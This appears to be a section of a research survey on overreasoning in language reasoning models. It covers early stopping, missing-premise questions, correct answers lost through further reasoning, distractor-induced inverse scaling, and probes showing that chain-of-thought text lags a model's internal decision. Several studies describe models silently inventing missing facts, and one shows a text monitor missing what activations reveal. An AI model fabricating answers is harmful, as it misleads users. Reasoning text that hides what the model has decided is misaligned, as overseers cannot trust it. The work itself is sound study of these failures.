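
### Whether a model can tell when to stop

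Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, measured waste in steps instead of tokens. Their Ratio of the First Correct Step is the number of the first step that contains the correct answer, divided by the total number of steps. A ratio of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it had the answer. They calculated the ratio only for correct replies, so unlike outcome efficiency, it doesn't fall when a model makes more errors.

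In tests of three small reasoning models on MATH500, more than half of each model's replies continued after the correct answer. One reply reached the answer in 500 tokens and went on for another 452. Qwen3-8B, the most capable of the three, was not much better at stopping than a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neither was DeepScaleR, a further-trained version of that distilled model.

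Huang and colleagues nevertheless argue that models "implicitly know" when to stop and that the usual way of generating text hides this. A model normally picks one token at a time from those it considers likely, and never compares one whole line of reasoning with another. Huang and colleagues built a search that develops several lines at once and keeps those with the highest average log-probability,

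Φ = (1/k) × Σ log p(yᵢ),

where k is the number of tokens so far and p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the question and everything before it. The search accepts a line of reasoning when the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning.

On 100 problems from MATH500, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters got 84% right with ordinary generation and averaged 3,419 tokens. With the search, it got 92% right and averaged 2,609. Accepting whichever line of reasoning finishes early would shorten replies anyway, so the comparison with a second search, which ranked lines only by their latest token, is more important. When this second search stopped at the first end marker, it averaged 2,129 tokens but got only 79% right. The model's confidence in the whole line of reasoning therefore helped identify which short replies were likely to be correct.

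"Know" is still a strong word for this, because the search shows only that short, correct lines of reasoning are among the model's most probable. It doesn't show that a model partway through an ordinary reply can detect that it has finished. The search also has to generate several lines to find a good one, so the shorter reply takes more computation than its length suggests.

Huang and colleagues then developed SAGE, a version of the search that works one step at a time, and used it in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model made eight attempts at each training problem, two of them using SAGE. The reward still depended on correct answers, with no penalty for length. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B's replies fell from 5,640 tokens to 3,015, while its accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. Accuracy on three harder sets changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. Retrained models also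 stopped at the first correct answer much more often.

Even the same training without SAGE shortened Qwen3-8B's MATH500 replies to 4,470 tokens. So rewarding correct answers doesn't always make reasoning longer, at least in a model that has already learned to reason at length. With SAGE, the model had more short, correct attempts to learn from, and it learned to write shorter replies without being directly rewarded for brevity.

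## Questions with a missing premise

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out a necessary fact. A good reply briefly says what is missing and perhaps asks for it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often write two to four times as much on such questions as on complete ones, and that many of these replies end in an invented answer.

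### Removing the premise

Fan and colleagues count a premise as missing if the question has exactly one valid answer with the premise but not without it. They built four sets of incomplete questions. The simplest consists of 50 formulas, such as ln(a + b), each with at least one undefined variable. For the second set, they shuffled the stories and questions in SVAMP, a collection of elementary school word problems, and picked 300 mismatched pairs by hand. In one, Paco eats some cookies and the question is how many pencils "she" has.

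The third set comes from GSM8K. The researchers took problems with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition at random, and threw out any problem that a person could still solve, which left 582. For the hardest set, they read through MATH500 and removed a necessary premise from 58 problems. The GSM8K and MATH500 sets also include the original version of each problem.

In one GSM8K problem with the discount removed, Kyle buys last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the model has to give the original price. GPT-4o replied that the answer depends on the discount and offered to calculate it if the user gave the rate. DeepSeek-R1 also noticed that the discount was missing, but it went on to consider whether sales tax applied, whether this was a trick question, and whether an earlier problem had stated the rate. After more than 30 paragraphs, it assumed a 25% discount and answered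 $26. The deleted discount was also 25%, so the model may have partly remembered the original problem.

### Longer replies, fewer refusals

Fan and colleagues tested five ordinary models and seven reasoning models. They used GPT-4o to judge from the last two paragraphs of each reply whether the model had declined to answer. The table shows some of the GSM8K results, with three ordinary models listed first, followed by reasoning models.

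| Model | Tokens, complete questions | Tokens, incomplete questions | Incomplete questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

When a premise was missing, the ordinary models wrote slightly less and every reasoning model wrote much more. Refusal rates differed less clearly between the two groups. OpenAI's o1 declined to answer as often as the best ordinary model, and the ordinary models answered about half of the questions that have no answer.

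Some of the extra reasoning on the MATH500 problems was probably useful, because showing that no single answer follows can take more work than solving the complete problem. That reason doesn't apply to the formulas, where an undefined variable is easy to spot. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,757 tokens on the formulas and declined to answer 6% of the time, while GPT-4o averaged 338 tokens and declined 70% of the time. The scoring of the formulas was harsh, since a reply that left the formula in terms of its variables counted as an answer. On the mismatched SVAMP questions, DeepSeek-R1 declined 84.3% of the time but averaged 1,996 tokens, against 122 for GPT-4o.

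The exact figures depend on the set-up. Peng and colleagues got different results when they ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the same incomplete GSM8K questions, even though both teams had the model choose its most probable token every time. In their test, the model's responses averaged 1,249 tokens and its refusal rate was 38.1%.

People don't seem to need extra time for incomplete questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) analysed responses from 83 volunteers to a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and found no clear difference in response time between the two. Reasoning models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, even though their prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop as soon as they noticed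 a gap.

Newer models also answer incomplete questions when they shouldn't. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored replies to 274 such questions from 0, for silently inventing the missing fact, to 100, for asking the user for it. Declining to answer earned 50. GPT-5 scored 20.07, the highest of nine models. Reasoning made no consistent difference. It lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 12.32 to 6.75 but raised that of Qwen-Plus from 6.66 to 7.48. Unsupported answers are therefore common in models with and without reasoning, while the sharp increase in length occurs mostly in reasoning models.

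### What the long replies contain

Fan and colleagues counted words that signal doubt or a change of direction. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 4 times per reply on complete GSM8K questions and about 45 times on incomplete ones. Its use of "alternatively" rose from 1.7 to 16.9 times per reply. GPT-4o used none of these words on either kind of question.

Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the first paragraph in each reply that mentioned a possible missing condition. DeepSeek-R1 raised this possibility in 95.5% of its replies to the incomplete GSM8K questions, on average in the second paragraph, but declined to answer only 16.5% of the questions. The 95.5% figure may overstate how often the model detected the missing condition, because it might also raise the possibility for complete questions, and the researchers report no matching count for those.

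Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found a lower detection rate. They tested two reasoning models on incomplete questions, including some of Fan's, and used a judge model that they had checked against human labels. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 detected the missing information in 45.3% of cases and declined to answer in 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and declined in 21.1%. Both models still answered in about 60% of the cases where they detected that information was missing.

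After the early suspicion, the reasoning is mostly guesswork. Fan and colleagues give the example of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, which had to find the value of ((γ)) + Ξ. It tried reading the double parentheses as the number of letters in "gamma", which would make the total 5 + 14 = 19, since Ξ is the 14th Greek letter. It also tried notation from chemistry, engineering and programming. More than 70 paragraphs later, it settled on Greek numerals, in which γ is 3 and Ξ is 60, and answered 63 because this might be expected in a competition or puzzle.

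Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, describe the same shift from remarks such as "we need to know" to "let us assume". In their preliminary tests, more than 47% of the tokens came after the first sign of uncertainty. Tsvilodub and colleagues found a higher share. The models they tested identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the reasoning, so about three quarters or more came afterward.

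Models can also keep reasoning past a point where they could have correctly refused to answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told models to reply "I don't know" to unsolvable mathematics problems. Some replies were still repeating themselves when they hit the limit of 10,000 tokens. When the researchers forced answers at different points in these replies, more than half produced a correct refusal at least once.

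### Self-doubt and a prompt that reduces it

Peng and colleagues tried to measure this kind of doubt on complete questions. They define self-doubt as repeatedly checking information that is already correct, in a needlessly long reply. Using a judge model, they found it in 62% of the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's replies on MATH500, but in only 13.5% on GSM8K-Zero and 5.9% on GSM8K. Most replies on all three sets were classed as overthinking, so most overreasoning on the easier questions took some other form. This weakens the claim that self-doubt is one of the main causes of overreasoning.

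Peng and colleagues tested a remedy on GSM8K-Zero, which was to instruct the model to check for missing information and otherwise answer in as few tokens as possible. The same instruction had a larger effect on Fan's incomplete questions. These are the results for Qwen3-32B.

| Source of the questions | Tokens, before and after | Declined, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 5,039 → 631 | 36.0% → 98.0% |
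| SVAMP | 1,771 → 319 | 82.0% → 97.0% |
| GSM8K | 2,957 → 530 | 43.0% → 81.9% |
| MATH500 | 6,081 → 3,669 | 61.5% → 82.4% |

On complete questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only slightly, from 95.8% to 94.6% on GSM8K and from 97.2% to 96.8% on MATH500. In the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, measured self-doubt fell from 62% to 38.2% on MATH500 but rose from 5.9% to 17.2% on GSM8K. Peng and colleagues suspect that the check they had asked for caused the rise.

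The instruction also gives the model a strong hint, and users who leave out a fact by accident won't think to add the instruction. Gu and colleagues therefore trained models to begin by stating whether a question is answerable, and to stop there if it isn't. After this training, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model declined 88.5% of incomplete questions, compared with 52.7% with an instruction like Peng's. Its replies to incomplete questions averaged 349 tokens instead of 2,606. But it also refused 7.6% of the complete questions.

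Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalized the reasoning that comes after the model has noticed the gap. Their reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a correct answer or a correct refusal and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence to mention missing information. A model could raise this reward by noticing the gap later, but in practice the models mostly stopped sooner. Across four small models, reasoning on unanswerable questions fell from 1,261 tokens to 591. Rewarding correct answers and refusals without the penalty left it at 1,170.

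### Pleasing the user or producing an answer

The two examples above suggest that models may keep guessing after noticing that they can't know the answer because they have a habit of producing the kind of answer that training rewarded. The deference that Peng and colleagues blame for rechecking is another possible cause, since it could make a model reluctant to say that a question is faulty. The replies do contain guesses about what the questioner meant, but these resemble the guesses of a student in an exam. DeepSeek-R1 considered what the question was testing, and s1.1-32B chose the answer that might be expected in a competition. Neither reply discussed what would make the user happy. However, a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to the causes of its behaviour.

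The length and refusal figures don't show whether deference to users explains the models' behavior. Fan and colleagues sent every question without any information about the user, so their experiment doesn't show how the replies would change for different users. Peng's instruction doesn't settle the question either, because it would work both on a model that defers to users and on one that had learned always to answer and needed to be told it could decline. Tsvilodub and colleagues did vary the request, telling models that the task was very important and that their reasoning should be detailed. This added 293 tokens on unanswerable questions and 160 on answerable ones, but the models may have just been following the instruction.

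Training experiments give better evidence. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on mathematics problems with known answers. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong answer or a refusal scored 0, so a guess could never score lower than "I don't know" and would sometimes score higher. The training prompts invited the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer, yet refusals of unanswerable questions fell by 80% or more in some cases.

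Song and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded models for refusing them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of a set of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after the ordinary training, but its GSM8K accuracy was 85% instead of 90%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved.

Tong and colleagues saw a similar loss in two Qwen3 models. After reinforcement learning on answerable questions only, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on incomplete questions fell from 22.81 to 8.66, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37% to 65%. The researchers had first trained the models on their own synthetic examples, which may have raised the starting scores. In a Llama model without that earlier training, the score on incomplete questions rose from 3.28 to 6.18.

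No human judged the answers in Song's training, so a tendency to please users isn't needed to explain why models answer questions that have no answer. The experiment doesn't rule out such a tendency, since two of the four models had already been instruction-tuned. It also measured refusals, not reasoning length, and didn't vary what the user seemed to want.

### Fifty replies from DeepSeek-R1

Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning that did too little to limit length produced the habit, and that distillation then spread it to other models. They tested only the claim about distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, on 50 replies that DeepSeek-R1 had written to the unsolvable formulas, then tested it on GSM8K.

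The model's replies became much longer on both complete and incomplete questions. It also began to write more when a premise was missing than when the question was complete, and it declined to answer less often. The training examples were formulas and the test questions were stories about everyday quantities, so the model had learned a general way of replying, not just facts about formulas. It learned this by imitating text, without a reward for correct answers or any contact with users. Distillation could therefore plausibly spread the fault, which fits the main results, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B shared its teacher's fault.

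The experiment can't show where DeepSeek-R1 got the habit, or which feature of its replies affected the model trained on them. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer only 6% of the formulas, so nearly all the training examples contained both long reasoning and an answer. Training a second copy of the model on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to complete questions would show whether long reasoning alone is enough to make a model stop declining.

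## Correct answers lost by further reasoning

A model can work out the correct answer, keep reasoning and finish with a wrong one. Outcome efficiency doesn't count this failure, because a reply earns credit for containing a correct solution even if the model later abandons it. Caldarella and colleagues developed a way to count such cases and concluded that reasoning models often lose correct answers because they don't stop in time. Such losses do occur, but their method probably overstates how common they are.

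### A forced answer after every step

Caldarella and colleagues let a model write its whole chain of thought and split it into steps at the line breaks. They then cut the chain after each step in turn and forced an answer by adding a first-person statement that the model had suddenly found it, followed by a space to fill in. A second model extracted the answer from that space. They also forced an answer before the first step, to test whether the model needed any reasoning. The reasoning up to the first correct forced answer is the shortest sufficient reasoning, and the rest is overreasoning.

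Write zᵢ = 1 if the forced answer after step i is correct and zᵢ = 0 if it isn't, and let n be the last step. For each question, h is 1 if some zᵢ = 1 but zₙ = 0, and 0 otherwise. The harmful rate for a set of Q questions is the average

H = (1/Q) × Σ h.

Suppose a model answers five questions, using three steps for each.

| Question | Forced answers after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps | Classification |
|---|---|---|
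| A | wrong, right, right, right | Harmless overreasoning |
| B | right, right, wrong, wrong | Harmful overreasoning |
| C | wrong, wrong, wrong, right | No overreasoning |
| D | right, wrong, wrong, right | Harmless overreasoning |
| E | wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong | Never solved |

Only question B is harmful, so H = 1/5 = 20%. The model's ordinary accuracy is 60%, because it finishes with the right answer to A, C and D. Stopping each chain at its first correct answer would also make B correct and raise accuracy to 80%. The gain from this ideal stopping always equals H, so the two figures are not separate pieces of evidence.

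### What ideal stopping gained

The main tests used five models that reason about both pictures and text, and six benchmarks covering diagrams, visual mathematics and general questions about images. The models could answer many of the questions they were able to solve without any reasoning.

Ideal stopping raised accuracy for every model on every benchmark, by nearly 10 percentage points on average. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, the gains ranged from 3.9 to 7.8 points. The largest gain was 23.3 points, for the model R1-VL on MathVision's mathematics problems, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 21.

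Caldarella and colleagues then tested two models on text alone, using AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model and test set | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, ideal stopping | Steps, full and ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 → 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 → 29.9 |
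| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 → 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 → 144.9 |

Taken literally, these results mean that Qwen3 reached the correct answer on more than 90% of the AIME problems but then lost it on a third of all the problems.

Caldarella and colleagues collected 4,842 harmful chains from the picture tests. A judge model compared each finished chain with its last correct point and classified the new error as visual, logical or a miscalculation. Miscalculation was not the most common type for any model on any benchmark. Visual errors made up as much as 73.8% of a model's harmful chains on one benchmark, and logical errors as much as 70.9% on another.

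In one example, a model correctly counted 6 in a picture question about bricks, then misread one side of the picture and changed its answer to 5. Another model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring, although it had already explained that herring would increase.

The judge had to choose one of the three types even in ambiguous cases, and none of them covered an early answer that was only a guess. If a model guessed correctly and later changed its answer, the judge would probably have called this a logical error, a type that includes changing an answer without new evidence.

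### Lucky guesses

Guesses are a serious problem for this method, because it uses the answer key to find the ideal stopping point. A lucky guess therefore counts as having known the answer. Imagine a model that knows nothing about a question with four options and guesses independently at five points. The chance that at least one guess is right is

1 − (3/4)⁵ = 76%.

Its last guess is right only 25% of the time, so its harmful rate would be 51%, even though it had no knowledge to lose.

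Real forced answers are not independent, because each comes from the same text as the one before plus a single step. The model will often repeat its answer, so each extra check adds less than a fresh guess would. But there are also many more than five checks, with Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaging about 125 steps.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should raise the harmful share most on multiple-choice questions, where a random answer has a good chance of being right. But among questions with at least one correct forced answer, the harmful share was lower for multiple-choice questions (0.11) than for free-form ones (0.24). The text-only tests showed the same pattern.

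This is good evidence that random picks among the options don't produce the whole effect, but it doesn't show how many of the multiple-choice cases are lucky guesses or rule out luck in the free-form ones. If a model switches between 5 and 6 bricks and one of those is correct, it will be right at some points whichever number it settles on. The two formats also involved different questions. If the free-form ones were harder, more chains would have ended in a wrong answer, so more could have contained an earlier correct one. A fairer comparison would use the same questions in both formats.

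Caldarella and colleagues also repeated the test on one model with different random seeds, a reworded forcing sentence and another model to extract the answers. The questions kept roughly the same order of difficulty, so the length of the shortest sufficient reasoning isn't entirely random. However, this stability could come mostly from questions that the model answers immediately or never solves, so it doesn't show that further reasoning harms the answers to the same questions each time.

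### Continuing again from a correct answer

A more direct test is to take a point where the model has a correct answer and let it continue several times. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did this. They distinguish two probabilities at each point t in a chain. One, πₜ, is the chance that the answer is correct if the model stops now. The other, Φₜ, is the chance that its final answer will be correct if it continues. The average gain from stopping is

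πₜ − Φₜ.

Two chains of reasoning can each have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer, even though the answer available now is 75% likely to be right in the first and 25% likely in the second. Stopping now would raise accuracy in the first chain and lower it in the second. Some probes of a model's internal activity predict whether the final answer will be correct, but that prediction would be the same for both chains, so it doesn't show which one to stop.

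Zhou and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH500. They made the model answer every 512 tokens and took the first correct answer within 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the chain ended. From each of the resulting 379 starting points, they generated four new continuations. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 starting points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

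The losses were concentrated in a few problems. The researchers generated eight new chains for each of 367 problems, and 3.4% of the chains reached a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one. Ten problems accounted for 40% of these chains. Chance alone wouldn't explain this concentration, so the model evidently has a persistent tendency to abandon correct answers on those problems.

Ideal stopping gained only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one, far less than the 20 to 33 points for Qwen3 and InternS1. Harder questions don't seem to explain the gap. The smaller model's final accuracy was only 48.8% on a set of olympiad problems, but it lost an early correct answer in just 3.8% of chains. Differences between the models may matter, since Zhou and colleagues tested none with more than 8 billion parameters.

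The number of checks probably matters too. On the same 240 chains, Zhou and colleagues found five lost answers when they checked every 512 or 1,024 tokens and seven when they checked every 256. These counts are too small to prove much, but Caldarella and colleagues checked at every line break, which gave many more chances for a correct answer to appear by luck. *ThinkBrake* (2025) forced an answer at the end of every sentence and also found a larger benefit than Zhou and colleagues did, with ideal stopping improving mathematics results by 8% and using 54% fewer reasoning tokens.

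A forced answer can also be a poor predictor of the model's final answer. At 90 of their points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a remark that the model had made an error, followed by a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time and repeated the inserted answer 64.4% of the time. But when it continued reasoning, it finished with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the 94.4% without the remark.

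Caldarella and colleagues also plotted how likely a model is to remain correct after its first correct answer. The probability drops to about 0.2 after roughly 100 further steps. But the picture-reasoning chains averaged only about 17 steps, so the far end of the graph comes from a small and unusual group of chains, probably those in which the model was already struggling.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much this kind of selection can make further reasoning look harmful. When they followed the same chains from one checkpoint to the next, up to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. Average accuracy among chains that were still running nevertheless fell after about 2,000 tokens, because chains with correct answers tended to finish earlier, leaving the harder problems behind.

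### Stopping without the answer key

Caldarella and colleagues also tried a practical rule of stopping once the forced answer had stayed the same for several steps in a row.

| Rule | Steps per chain | Accuracy | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| Same answer for five steps | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
| Same answer for two steps | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

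The paper concludes that early stopping removes harmless overreasoning but not the harmful kind. The accuracy figures support this, since stopping early lowered accuracy instead of recovering correct answers that further reasoning had lost.

The increase in the harmful rate (H) is harder to accept. Accuracy plus H is the share of questions for which the model was correct at some point, and cutting a chain short can't increase that share. But the sum is 76.6% without early stopping and 82.7% with the five-step rule, so either the shortened chains were not the beginnings of the full chains, or the rates are not comparable.

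VL-Rethinker and DualMind-VLM had similar accuracy, but the harmful rate was somewhat lower for DualMind-VLM, which produced shorter chains, although the two models also differ in other ways. VL-Rethinker, whose training encouraged it to reason, averaged 23.4 steps and had a harmful rate of 11.1%. DualMind-VLM, which was trained to choose whether to reason, averaged 11.2 steps and had a rate of 8.6%.

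Zhou and colleagues also had little success with practical rules for stopping early. None of the 44 settings they tried on the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved accuracy while saving tokens. One rule, which stopped the model when successive answers agreed, cut the average from 2,808 tokens to 1,625 but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. Even a perfect rule could have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, so the main benefit of stopping these models early is that they use fewer tokens.

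### Easy questions with distracting details

Apple researchers had described a milder version of the problem in June 2025, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave models puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. On the easiest puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found a correct solution early in its reasoning and then explored wrong ones. Versions of the same models without reasoning did as well or better on these puzzles, with fewer tokens. The main reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), disputes a different result, that accuracy falls to zero on hard puzzles. Lawsen attributes the fall to limits on the length of replies and to some puzzles that had no solution. These objections don't affect the result on easy puzzles, but exploring wrong solutions mostly just wastes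 effort unless the model ends up choosing one.

Another way to look for harm is to ask a model the same question many times and compare its shorter and longer replies. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, generating ten replies to each question in GSM8K and MATH. For most combinations of model and test set, accuracy rose slightly from the shortest replies to somewhat longer ones and then fell. The shortest of the ten replies was correct for more than 60% of questions. But the mistakes may cause the extra length, because a model that makes a mistake may get stuck and write more.

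Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by also controlling how much the models reasoned. "Inverse scaling" here means that accuracy falls as models reason more. They tested nine reasoning models from 2025: three Claude models from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, two from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-R1.

The simplest questions mention two items, such as an apple and an orange, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. The researchers inserted one to five irrelevant details between the items and the question. One set of 2,500 questions used numerical statements, such as ones about probabilities, and another 2,500 used snippets of Python code. All nine models were almost always right on the numerical set when they did little or no reasoning.

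In the "natural" version of the experiment, Gema and colleagues let each model decide how long to reason, then ranked five replies to each question by length, much as Su and colleagues did. In the "controlled" version, they asked for specific amounts of reasoning and averaged the results for each amount. Every group answered the same questions, so the groups can't differ just because a confused model might write more than it was asked to.

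Claude Opus 4 got worse in both versions. On the numerical set, its accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek-R1 fell much further in the natural version, from 70% to 30% with five irrelevant details, but showed no such decline in the controlled one. Much of its decline in the natural version may therefore have come from confusion that caused both the longer reasoning and the errors. OpenAI's o3 stayed mostly stable, with a slight decline in the natural version.

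The results for Claude are the best evidence here that longer reasoning itself can cause errors. One weakness is that the controlled instructions required the model to use all of its allotted tokens, which might have suggested that the question was harder than it looked. The researchers therefore ran a third version in which they told the models they didn't need to use the whole allowance. The Claude models still became less accurate as the allowance grew.

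The type of distraction also affected accuracy. With Python snippets, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled version. o3's accuracy rose with longer reasoning but remained lower overall than Claude's.

Gema and colleagues read the chains of thought to see how the errors arose. Models often became distracted by the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. They seemed to try to use every piece of information in the question. This approach is sensible for school mathematics problems, which rarely include facts that the solution doesn't need.

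A further experiment tested whether familiar wording triggers long solutions. In one question, models were told that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models typically wrote that the question resembled the birthday paradox, a well-known probability problem, and started the complicated solution. In the controlled version, o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant details, apparently because these made the famous problem harder to recognize.

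Gema and colleagues suggest that training has rewarded models for recognizing known problems. Their result fits the prediction that easy questions trigger overreasoning when they resemble training problems, since the wording of the question changed while nothing about the user did. They didn't examine the training itself, so their explanation is an inference.

The same pattern appeared when models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were less informative, and its predictions got worse. Showing it a few students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

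These declines depend on the kind of question. Gema and colleagues found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including ASDIV and GSM8K, where accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. They acknowledge that most of their questions are artificial and designed to expose particular faults, so the results don't indicate how often the problem arises in everyday use.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) extended the work to four existing benchmarks. Without added distractions, longer replies were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. With misleading material added, the models wrote more, and longer replies were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested. The researchers ranked replies by their natural length, so the results may again reflect confusion as well as harm from the extra reasoning.

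## What a model has decided while it is still reasoning

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning shows what it would choose at that point, but interrupts the reasoning. Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods and compared the results with what a reader could learn from the chain of thought. On easy questions, they could often predict the model's final answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. They call this "performative" reasoning. The measurements are good evidence that much of the text was unnecessary, but don't show that the model was performing for an audience.

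### Three ways to predict the final answer

The main tests used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a 57-subject test that mostly requires recalling facts. The harder ones were the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a more difficult subset of GPQA. Every question has four options. All three methods predict the option the model will eventually choose, whether or not it is correct. A lucky early guess therefore counts only if it matches the model's final answer. This avoids a weakness of the studies that used forced answers to count correct answers that the model later lost.

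A probe is a small classifier trained to find a particular piece of information in a model's activations. The simplest kind uses the activations for one token at a time. In DeepSeek-R1 it predicted the final answer only 31.9% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which combines the activations for all the text so far and learns how much weight to give each token. They trained it on chains of thought cut off at random points so that it would work at any stage. Averaged over every point in the reasoning, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to 528 new MMLU questions with 88% accuracy.

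The forced answer works much as in earlier studies, with the model made to choose a letter.

The last method uses only the text. A monitor model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the chain of thought up to a given step and inferred which option the first model was heading for. Its prompt told it not to solve the question itself, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference. These rules stop the monitor from using its own knowledge, but they also make it name an option later. The probe and the forced answer always pick a letter, so they will sometimes be right by chance when the monitor abstains. These differences account for some of the gap between the methods.

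### Easy recall and hard science

In one reply to a history question, the probe gave option B a probability above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probability didn't change.

Boppana and colleagues define performativity informally as the gap in accuracy between the probe, or the forced answer, and the monitor at the same point. To get a single figure for a whole test, they compare how fast the two accuracies rise. They divide the chains into intervals of 5%, fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and average

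|ΔA(probe) − ΔA(monitor)|,

where ΔA is the slope of the accuracy curve. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the whole chain, while the monitor's rises from 25% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.70, so the rate is 0.60. If both rise from 30% to 80%, the rate is zero, because each step of text tells the reader about as much as it adds to the prediction from inside the model.

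| Model and test set | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate of 0.417 doesn't mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was performative. The rate also misses constant gaps. It would be zero if the monitor stayed 30 points behind the probe throughout, so the accuracy curves are important too. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were well ahead of the monitor from the beginning. On GPQA, all the methods started much lower and improved together as the reasoning went on.

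The contrast between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA was more than half its rate on MMLU. The probes may partly explain the difference. The researchers trained them only on MMLU, and their accuracy on GPQA was 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS also wrote fewer steps, which makes its slopes harder to estimate. But the probes can't be the whole explanation, because forced answers need no training and show the same weaker contrast.

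### Smaller models

The same questions are harder for a smaller model, so its answer should take longer to settle. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU with four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over the whole chain, the best probe was 55% accurate for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion, it was 88% accurate. In the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The researchers conclude that smaller models need more of their reasoning, which agrees with the earlier finding that reasoning on simple tasks helps small models most.

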